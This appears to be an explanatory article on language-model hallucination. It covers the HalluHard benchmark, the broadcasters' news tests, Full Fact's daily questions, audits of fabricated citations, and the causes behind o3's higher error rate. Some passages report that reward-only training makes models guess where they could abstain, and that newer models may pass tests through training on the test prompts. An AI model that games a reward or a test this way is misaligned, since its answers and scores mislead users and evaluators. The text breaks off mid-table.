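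For law, research and medicine, an automated judge picks out individual claims that come with a citation. It searches the web for the cited source in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, selects the relevant passages, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. Opening the full text matters because a search result's short extract may omit the passage needed for these checks. The judge does not count hedges or claims without a citation.

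Code seldom comes with citations, so the judge reads each response as a whole and fails it if it contains even one package that doesn't exist or function that doesn't work as written. An example is importing `dataframe` from the Python library NumPy, which has nothing by that name.

To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues based their published results on 500 of the 950 opening questions, with 100 from each of the three citation-based domains and all 200 from coding. They checked up to five claims per answer.

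### Results and the effect of web search

The February results cover models released up to December 2025. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for some of them. The rate is per response for coding and per claim for the other domains, so the average mixes two units.

| Model | Average | Medicine | Research | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
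| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 67.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

On the *HalluHard* website, Fan and colleagues report hallucination rates of about 30% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking with search. That figure is right for Claude Opus 4.5, but their own table lists 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

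Turning search on is an intervention, since the model and the opening questions stay the same. It lowered the average hallucination rate by about 16 points for GPT-5.2-thinking and about 30 for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in coding, but by only two and three points, which could be chance. Search helped most in research and medicine, where the rates without it were highest.

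OpenAI's own figures on FActScore, an older and easier test, show a similar pattern. OpenAI reported error rates of 1.0% to 5.7% for five models with browsing on, and 3.7% to 37.7% for those five and two others with browsing off.

Fan and colleagues also varied the temperature, which made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at 1. Random token choice is therefore not a major source of errors overall on this test, though individual answers could have changed in both directions without moving the average. Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering cut its rate in law from 46.4% to 25.7% at the highest setting, but the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% in law at every reasoning setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning also tended to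 produce longer answers with more citations, which created more opportunities for error.

### Invented references and real ones that don't fit

A model can cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper for something it doesn't say. In Fan and colleagues' example of the second error, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the reference to it is accurate, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper was real would miss the error.

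Fan and colleagues published separate figures for the research questions. The values marked ≈ are the share of claims with a real reference that doesn't support them, calculated by subtracting the share with a failed reference from the overall rate.

| Model | Reference failed | Real reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | ≈47% | ≈25% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6% | ≈46% | ≈47% |
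| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | ≈45% | ≈16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | ≈23% | ≈70% |

Search removed most of the failed references for both models. Among the real references, the share that didn't support the claim fell from about two thirds to about half for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from about three quarters to about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of all GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that had a real but unsupportive reference hardly changed, because far more of its references were real with search.

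Claude's lower error rate may come from the sources it cites rather than from more careful reading. Claude cited more encyclopedia-type pages and GPT more research papers, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found. A model that cites a paper after seeing only its title and abstract will often get the details wrong.

Some failed references are less serious than an invented paper. In one case, the judge rejected a real article because the citation gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The judge also counts a claim as a hallucination if the source only partly supports it.

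To check the judge, two postgraduate students annotated more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references and 88% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content decisions. In a sample of 100 claims from the law domain, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content decisions. Disagreement on 12% of claims could shift a rate by at most 12 points, and by less if the errors partly cancel. That could change the order of models with similar scores, but a rate of 84% would still be very high after correction.

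### Do early errors cause later ones?

In law, research and medicine, the rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that the models build on their own mistakes, since each new answer depends on the whole conversation so far. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. In the research domain, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%) and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

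The repeated references fit this explanation but don't establish it. A model whose parameters link a topic with the wrong paper might cite that paper twice even without its earlier answer in the context. Most of the wrong references did not reappear, so repetition can account for only part of the later errors. An early mistake could still do harm in other ways, for instance if a follow-up question is based on a false claim.

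The questions also change between turns. In coding, the rates fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to requests narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function. In law or medicine, more specific follow-ups could instead be harder, because they call for details that appear in few sources. The second model also writes its follow-ups in response to each conversation, so no two models face exactly the same later questions.

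The design therefore cannot separate the effect of earlier errors from that of harder questions. An experiment could do so by asking the same third question after two versions of the conversation of equal length, one with the model's original mistakes and one with those mistakes corrected. If the model made fewer errors after the corrected version, the earlier mistakes would have caused the difference. The benchmark does not establish the HalluHard website's claim that models err more in later turns "because they condition on their own earlier mistakes."

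### Obscure items and invented ones

High rates on HalluHard could mean that models readily make things up, or that obscure details are hard to get right. Fan and colleagues investigated this with 350 short questions, some about invented things, such as a mountain called Everbriar, and others about real but little-known artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations. They used the same question templates for real and invented artworks and papers.

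The models abstained more often on invented items and made more errors on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title matches nothing in the training data, while an obscure one has left enough of a trace for the model to attempt an answer but not to get it right. The comparison supports the idea that some familiarity encourages guessing. But nobody checked or varied the training data, so it doesn't show what the models had learned about each item.

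The coding results fit the same pattern. GPT-5 made errors in 29% of its Python responses and 62% of its responses in Elixir, a much less common language. But the languages also differ in other ways, so how often they appear in training text may not explain the whole gap.

### Why one model gets such different rates

GPT-5 has taken all the tests discussed so far, though not always with the same reasoning setting:

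| Test | GPT-5's rate | What the rate counts | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, late 2025 | above 10% | Summaries with an unsupported claim | The supplied article |
| HalluHard, without search | 65% with reasoning | Cited claims, or whole responses in coding | The model's parameters |
| AA-Omniscience | ≈49% of all questions | Wrong short answers | The model's parameters |

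Fan and colleagues report a hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, even without browsing. LongFact counts single claims, as HalluHard does outside coding, so the unit cannot explain the gap between 1% and 65%. It also cannot explain why Vectara's rates are lower than HalluHard's. Vectara fails a whole summary for one bad claim, and HalluHard's rates would be even higher if it scored answers that way.

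The task probably explains most of the difference. To summarise an article, a model has to keep to the text it is given. For HalluHard, it has to recall a specialised fact and name a source, and get both right. Search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate on research questions from 84% to 30% with the same judge, which suggests how much access to sources matters. Even with search, the model had to find the right source, whereas Vectara supplies it.

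The judges also apply different standards. HHEM scores a summary against one known article, and Vectara uses 0.5 as the cutoff. HalluHard's judge must first find the source, and it rejects claims with small citation errors or only partial support. Running both judges on the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from this difference in standards.

The tests also differ in how easily a model can avoid answering. The instructions for AA-Omniscience state that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. Vectara allows a refusal only when the text is unusable. HalluHard's judge doesn't penalise expressions of doubt, but its questions call for long answers full of cited facts. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on their short questions than in these long answers.

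Even a developer's figures for its own model can change within hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The same afternoon, it changed that rate to 2% and lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said the corrected figures were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

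## Errors in ordinary use: news, public information and invented references

AA-Omniscience and HalluHard consist of questions chosen to be hard for models. People also ask chatbots much simpler questions, such as who the Pope is or whether they need identification to vote, and some paste the answers into work that others will read. Broadcasters and fact-checkers have tested chatbots on everyday questions, and other researchers have searched published papers for references to studies that don't exist.

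### What the broadcasters' 45% consists of

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June. The questions were ones that audiences had actually asked, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on five points:

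- **Accuracy**, including whether quotations matched the original words.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources given supported the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the answer made clear which was which.
- **Editorialising:** whether the answer added a point of view that the cited source didn't contain.
- **Context:** whether a reader who wasn't an expert would get a complete picture.

The journalists could rate each point "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and some kind of issue in 81%.

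The 45% counts answers with a significant issue of any kind, so it is not a hallucination rate. The journalists recorded significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers, accuracy issues in 20%, missing context in 14%, and confusion of opinion with fact in 6%. These figures overlap because one answer can have several issues. Subtracting the 20% with accuracy issues from the 45% leaves 25% of all answers, more than half of those with a significant issue, in which the journalists found no factual error that they rated as significant.

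Sourcing issues ranged from missing links to invented ones. An answer that correctly names the World Cup's host countries but gives no link contains nothing false. Perplexity made a faithfulness error when it told the German broadcaster ARD that ARD's own news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, because the cited report did not describe it that way. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also produced plausible links to pages that don't exist. Poor sourcing can also make false statements hard to detect. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF many figures on China's exports that appeared in neither of the sources it cited, and the journalist found it nearly impossible to check whether they were true.

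Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing total:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants hardly differed in accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini stood out because 42% of its answers linked to no specific page, and because it often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without citing anything by that broadcaster. The prompts asked for the broadcaster's sources, and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by mentioning the broadcaster's name, though they can't be sure. Asking the same questions without that request would test this. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind would have been about 34% (calculated here).

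### Out-of-date answers

Many of the factual errors were statements that had once been true. In late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. In response to a BBC question, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That answer could pass a check against the cited article alone, because the error came from the article's age. In other cases the source was current but the answer misrepresented it. Gemini's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT described US tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", when the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

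Questions about changing events most often produced answers with significant issues. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found such issues in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This pattern helps predict where errors will occur, but it doesn't show that outdated information causes them. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was also among the questions with the most issues, at 40%, and it is hard because it calls for a judgement.

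A smaller BBC test from December 2024 allows a rough comparison over time. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237 in the later test. The drop in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be chance, since its standard error is nearly four points (calculated here). The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first test and free ones in the second, so the comparison can't separate changes in the models from the switch to free versions.

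Refusals fell from 3% of questions to 0.5%. The EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, which saw a similar fall and blamed it for a rise in false answers. That explanation is plausible, but the BBC's figures for Gemini don't fit it well. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first test and none in the second, yet the share of its answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%. Other improvements may have outweighed any harm from answering more often.

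In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had probably not published another round by then. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, released a different news test in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. The difference from the EBU's 20% doesn't show that accuracy had worsened, because Forum AI counted any factual error, graded answers with its own AI model, and asked different questions. Forum AI's 90% failure rate on elections combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, much as the EBU's 45% combines five kinds of fault.

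### Full Fact's daily questions

The EBU study collected its answers over a couple of weeks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers changed from day to day. It put 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff annotated the answers by hand for factuality, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

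Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports that the models answered many of the questions reliably. None of them repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. Some presented old figures or rules as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, so an answer that is correct for a reader in England might be wrong for one in Scotland.

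TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the findings, describes several cases. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had been £9.95 since June 2025. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others.

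The occasional right answers suggest, as in Kim and colleagues' rewording test, that missing knowledge wasn't the problem, unless those answers came from web searches that the models didn't run on other days. Random token choice, different search results and unannounced changes to a model could all make answers switch between right and wrong. Asking the same question a hundred times on one day, with the same model and search results, would show how much of the switching is random.

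### The small-boats sum

One of Full Fact's questions was how many migrants reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out where the number had come from:

14,526 (arrivals from 1 January to 1 August) − 2,316 (arrivals in July) = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the total runs to 1 August instead of 31 July. Subtracting July therefore leaves January to June plus 1 August, so the answer is too high by the number of people who arrived that day.

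Someone checking Gemini's answer could confirm both original figures and the arithmetic and still miss the mistake. The error also shows that current information doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the total Gemini apparently used was only three days old.

Full Fact's reconstruction explains more than most accounts of a single error, because it reproduces the wrong answer exactly, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and predicts what would have corrected it. But Full Fact inferred the cause from the output and did not test it. Gemini might have done the sum itself, or it might have copied 12,210 from a page whose author had made the same mistake. To test the explanation, researchers could give Gemini the same question and documents again, changing only the total and its end date. If Gemini then answered correctly, but still answered 12,210 when given the original total, the mismatched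 dates would be the cause. That would not explain why Gemini calculated the figure instead of quoting the official one.

### References to studies that don't exist

Scientific references can be checked on a much larger scale than news answers, because software can look up whether a cited paper exists. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked the references in 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science, published between January 2023 and March 2026. The results appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026, and Business News This Week published the university's account of them in *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026).

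The team's software searched online databases for the title of each of the 21.6 million references that had a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. It classified 1,135 references in 619 papers as fabricated because it found no match for their titles. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 of these and confirmed 85.8%, which suggests that about 970 of the 1,135 were fabricated. The audit could also have missed fabricated references, since it didn't check those without a DOI.

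Only about one reference in 19,000 was suspect, but the share of papers with at least one was rising:

| Year of publication | Affected papers per 10,000 | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.3 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 15.4 | 1 in 650 |
| January to March 2026 | 23.0 | 1 in 435 |

Twenty-seven papers had five or more fabricated references each and together accounted for over a third of the total. Topaz's team applied the rates to the roughly seven million papers published in these fields over the period and estimated that about 8,500 contain at least one fabricated reference.

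The audit alone can't show that language models invented the references. As Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) points out, authors also make mistakes. The data begin in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, so they include no baseline from before it. The ranking of fields also doesn't simply follow likely AI use. Physics had 25.6 affected papers per 10,000 and computer science only 11.1, although computer scientists were presumably early to adopt the tools.

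Other evidence does point to language models as a source of invented references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large repositories. Non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, and were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. This is still an association, since authors who use AI might also be less careful in other ways, but carelessness alone wouldn't explain the timing of the rise.

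The trend in invented citations is more certain than their number. Yin estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone. An earlier audit by Topaz's team, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 in 2.5 million medical papers over roughly three years. The studies covered different literature, but a gap this large probably also reflects differences in which references they could check and how they identified fake ones.

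In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published the previous September. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese report on the retraction, gives the authors' explanation that they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a medical database, into formatted references. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. An ID contains no author or title, so a model that doesn't look it up must either recall the paper from its parameters or invent a reference. The report doesn't establish whether Copilot searched the database and failed or never searched it.

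### Newer models that invent fewer

In November 2026, *Nature* reported on a study with seemingly contrary results. Researchers collected 50 behavioural traits of language models described in papers between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, nearly half of the traits had largely disappeared from newer models, on average about 16 months after they were first described. The newest models never or almost never invented references. Three traits had become stronger, including a tendency to approve of the user's preferences.

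The researchers described the work in a blog post, and it has not been peer reviewed. Using the original prompts keeps the test the same for every model, but developers may have trained newer models on those prompts or on discussions of them. A model could then pass the test and still invent references when a user words the request differently.

A September preprint from Topaz's team reports much worse results. When the team asked 26 models for medical references, the models fabricated 55% of them, according to Business News This Week. Different models and prompts could explain much of the disagreement. Search access might also matter, since it removed most of the failed references in HalluHard. Running both sets of prompts on the same models, with and without search, would show which difference matters most.

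### How fakes can increase while models improve

Even if the 50-trait study is right about the newest models, it doesn't conflict with the *PNAS* audit. One concerns a model's error rate, and the other the errors that end up in print. For each model m, let u be the number of references that authors take from it, r the share it invents, and s the share of invented references that nobody removes before publication. The number of invented references in print is then

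N = Σ uₘ × rₘ × sₘ

where Σ means adding up the results for all the models in use. An invented example shows how N can grow while newer models improve:

| | References taken (u) | Share invented (r) | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, old model | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Year 3, old model | 200,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| Year 3, new model | 800,000 | 1% | 8,000 |

In the third year, authors take 80% of their references from a model that hardly ever invents any, and the average error rate falls from 20% to 4.8%. Yet the number of invented references rises from 20,000 to 48,000. If authors and journals catch half of them in both years, the number published still rises from 10,000 to 24,000. Most of the invented references in the third year come from the old model, which authors use twice as much as before.

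The *PNAS* audit reports the share of affected papers, so growth in the total number of papers can't by itself explain the increase. If language models are the cause, a larger proportion of authors must have used them, or authors must have used them for more references or checked their output less. Topaz told *Nature* that the reason was probably wider use, including use of older models.

Older models stay in use long after better ones appear. The EBU study used free versions because most people were likely to use them, and ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o, which was already a year old. In an earlier trial in 2026, Full Fact couldn't tell which version people were using in apps, so it sampled three Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much newer 3.1 Pro.

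Publication adds a further delay. A paper printed in February 2026 may have spent months in review, and its authors may have compiled the references well before they submitted it. The audit stops in March 2026, so the late-2026 models in the retest can't have contributed to any paper it covers.

An improvement should therefore appear sooner in preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Topaz's team found fabricated references in 37.2 of every 10,000 preprints on the medical server medRxiv, compared with 16.4 of every 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. Reviewers and editors may have removed some of the fakes. The peer-reviewed articles may also have been written earlier, when fewer authors used language models. Following the same manuscripts from preprint to journal would separate these two explanations.

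Checking determines the share s, and references are easy to check. Many publishers now use software to detect fake ones, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova, and Topaz's team recommends checking every submission this way. But fake references that get through tend to remain in published papers. When the team did its audit, journals had retracted only two of the 619 affected papers.

People who get news from chatbots have no comparable filter. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a Reuters Institute survey in which weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 4% of respondents said they often or always clicked through to the original sources. If the number of questions grew in proportion to use, the error rate would have to fall by 30% to keep the number of wrong answers constant.

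Invented references also turn up in court filings, where they are usually reported as a count. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with citations or other material invented by AI. Its total shows that the problem recurs, but it cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI or how many of those contained no errors. A case is also counted only if a judge or an opponent notices the fake and the court mentions it in a decision. The total could therefore grow because more people use the tools or because judges have begun checking citations more carefully, even if the models' error rate is falling.

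## OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini: a rise in errors without an agreed cause

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On OpenAI's own test of facts about people, o3 gave wrong answers twice as often as the older o1, and OpenAI did not know why. Researchers have since tested several possible causes, but only on other models.

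### More attempts, and more of them wrong

The test, PersonQA, is OpenAI's in-house set of questions about people, with publicly available facts as the answers. OpenAI (2025) published these results and those on SimpleQA in the models' system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Values marked ≈ are 100% minus the sum of the other two columns.

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
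|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | ≈37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | ≈8% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | ≈16% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | ≈9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | ≈0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | ≈1% |

OpenAI defines its hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, so the last column assumes that OpenAI divided both figures by all questions and that the remaining questions were abstentions. Under that assumption, o1 attempted 63% of PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. If OpenAI instead divided wrong answers by attempted questions only, attempts rose from 56% to 88%, a similar pattern.

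On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers per 100 questions than o1, but also 17 more wrong ones. It guessed far more often, with a conditional rate of about 80%, against 30% for o1. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, o3 would have scored 26 and o1 31.

OpenAI remarks that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which yields more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The figures fit that description. OpenAI found the effect minor on SimpleQA, perhaps because o1 already attempted about 91% of the questions, which left few more for o3 to attempt. But the remark doesn't explain why o3 attempted questions that o1 did not, and OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

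OpenAI partly attributed o4-mini's errors to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. This can explain the model's low accuracy but not its guessing, because a model that lacks a fact can still abstain. The earlier o3-mini, also a small reasoning model, had a PersonQA hallucination rate of only 14.8%.

### What each candidate cause predicts

At least four causes could lie behind the rise, and they don't all predict the same results.

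| Candidate cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model makes more claims | Right and wrong claims both increase, but the share of claims that are wrong need not |
| Small models store less knowledge | Web search removes most of the gap between small and large models |
| Training rewards only a correct final answer | Abstentions fall, and return if developers reward them |
| Errors creep in during long reasoning | The same model makes more errors when it reasons for longer |

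These causes can work together. Rewarding correct answers could lead a model to make more claims, and guessing produces more errors in a model that knows little.

### Rewarding only the right answer

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with answers that software can check, such as competition mathematics. If a correct answer scores one point and any other response scores zero, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes scores a point. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how such training affects how often a model abstains in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

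The researchers trained four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then measured how often the models abstained on questions that nobody can answer: 600 mathematical word problems, 246 competition problems altered with the help of another model, and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. In one altered problem, someone writes down a run of consecutive whole numbers and erases one. The problem gives the average of the rest and asks for the erased number, but omits where the run begins. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

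Abstention fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, the models abstained on no more than about a fifth of the questions on average.

Shi and colleagues also ran the training with 10% of the ordinary problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and gave the model a point for abstaining on those. The table shows how often the models abstained on each set of unanswerable questions after ordinary training and after training that included unanswerable problems.

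| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five points or less, though it fell by up to ten on a set of only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy fell further, and Qwen2.5-7B's average went from about 55% to 45%.

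The two training runs start from the same model and differ only in a tenth of the problems and the reward for them, so this difference must have caused the change in abstention. The tests can't establish Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The solvable test questions came from mathematics and a little physics, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every general-knowledge question would also have scored close to 100% on the factual set. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining on a solvable problem that was too hard for the model. PersonQA's questions are of this kind, since they have answers the model may not know.

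The experiment therefore makes the reward a plausible cause of o3's guessing but does not show that it was the cause. It also does not count needless abstentions alongside false answers, as Yu and colleagues called for.

### Different training, different results

Unlike OpenAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model, R1, did better on SimpleQA after post-training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked for an explanation in the order of training stages. They compared 12 released reasoning models with related non-reasoning models in closed-book tests on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions.

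The four models fine-tuned on long worked reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning gained accuracy on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The three models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy in five of six comparisons. The largest drop was for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. The five models that were only fine-tuned, usually on reasoning copied from a stronger model, each lost 0.4 to 9.6 points of accuracy, averaged over the two tests.

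Yao and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination, but one can happen without the other. By their measure, o3 would be less prone to hallucination than o1 because its accuracy on PersonQA was 12 points higher, even though it gave twice as many wrong answers. A model can also lose accuracy without telling the user anything false. In one of their examples, a model repeats a supposed quotation from a television series in its reasoning until it runs out of space, and never gives an answer.

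They then looked for faults in the reasoning behind wrong answers, using one model for each kind of training. The reasoning repeated the same flawed idea in 6% to 18% of the wrong answers. In 1% to 5%, the answer didn't match the reasoning. For example, one model's reasoning identified Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band, but its answer was Fred Hager. Even in the model with the most faults, more than three quarters of the wrong answers had neither, so these faults can't be the main source of the errors.

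The evidence about calibration is mixed in quality. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The match improved in the one tested model that had gone through both stages and worsened in the other three. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether its answer would be right, and concluded that one-stage training partly erases information about uncertainty. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA, and one is 15.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, which leaves the conclusion without visible support.

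Yao and colleagues did not train any of the models, and they acknowledge that training data and other settings differed. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, which does not measure the effect of its training. Large-scale forgetting looks unlikely, since the model whose parameters had changed most gained accuracy, while DeepMath-Zero, whose parameters had changed least, lost 20 points on TriviaQA. According to the January 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, it is still debated whether models with the full sequence of training hallucinate more.

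### Longer reasoning with the same model

Two benchmarks from 2026 varied how much models reasoned and found little effect on error rates, which is evidence against the idea that long reasoning itself produces the errors. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which uses a simulated grid world with a known true state, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% without reasoning and 4.8% to 5.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to about 8%, mostly because of questions about cause and effect, where it rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

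*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models gave false answers more often overall than non-reasoning models, but they abstained more when asked only whether the thing existed. A larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate of false answers, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did better at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. Its results are harder to interpret, however, because it often exceeded the length limit at the medium and high settings.

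On this evidence, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models seems to come more from how developers trained them than from reasoning length. HalluHard's results are consistent with this, since more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 in law and made no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. But none of these tests is PersonQA, and OpenAI's system card has no results for o3 at different reasoning lengths.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reaches a different conclusion for models that interpret images. Eight reasoning models did worse than the models they were built on in five tests of visual hallucination, at two model sizes. The paper attributes this to reasoning itself because size made no difference. But the reasoning models had also received additional training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that training.

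### GPT-5 and the fall in errors

OpenAI's next flagship reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did much better than o3 on several tests in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, with browsing on, its share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes* gives the rates behind the 65% figure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gives the rates behind the 78% figure but mistakenly pairs them with the 65%.

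Adding GPT-4o, which doesn't use long reasoning, changes the picture of o3:

| What OpenAI counted | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
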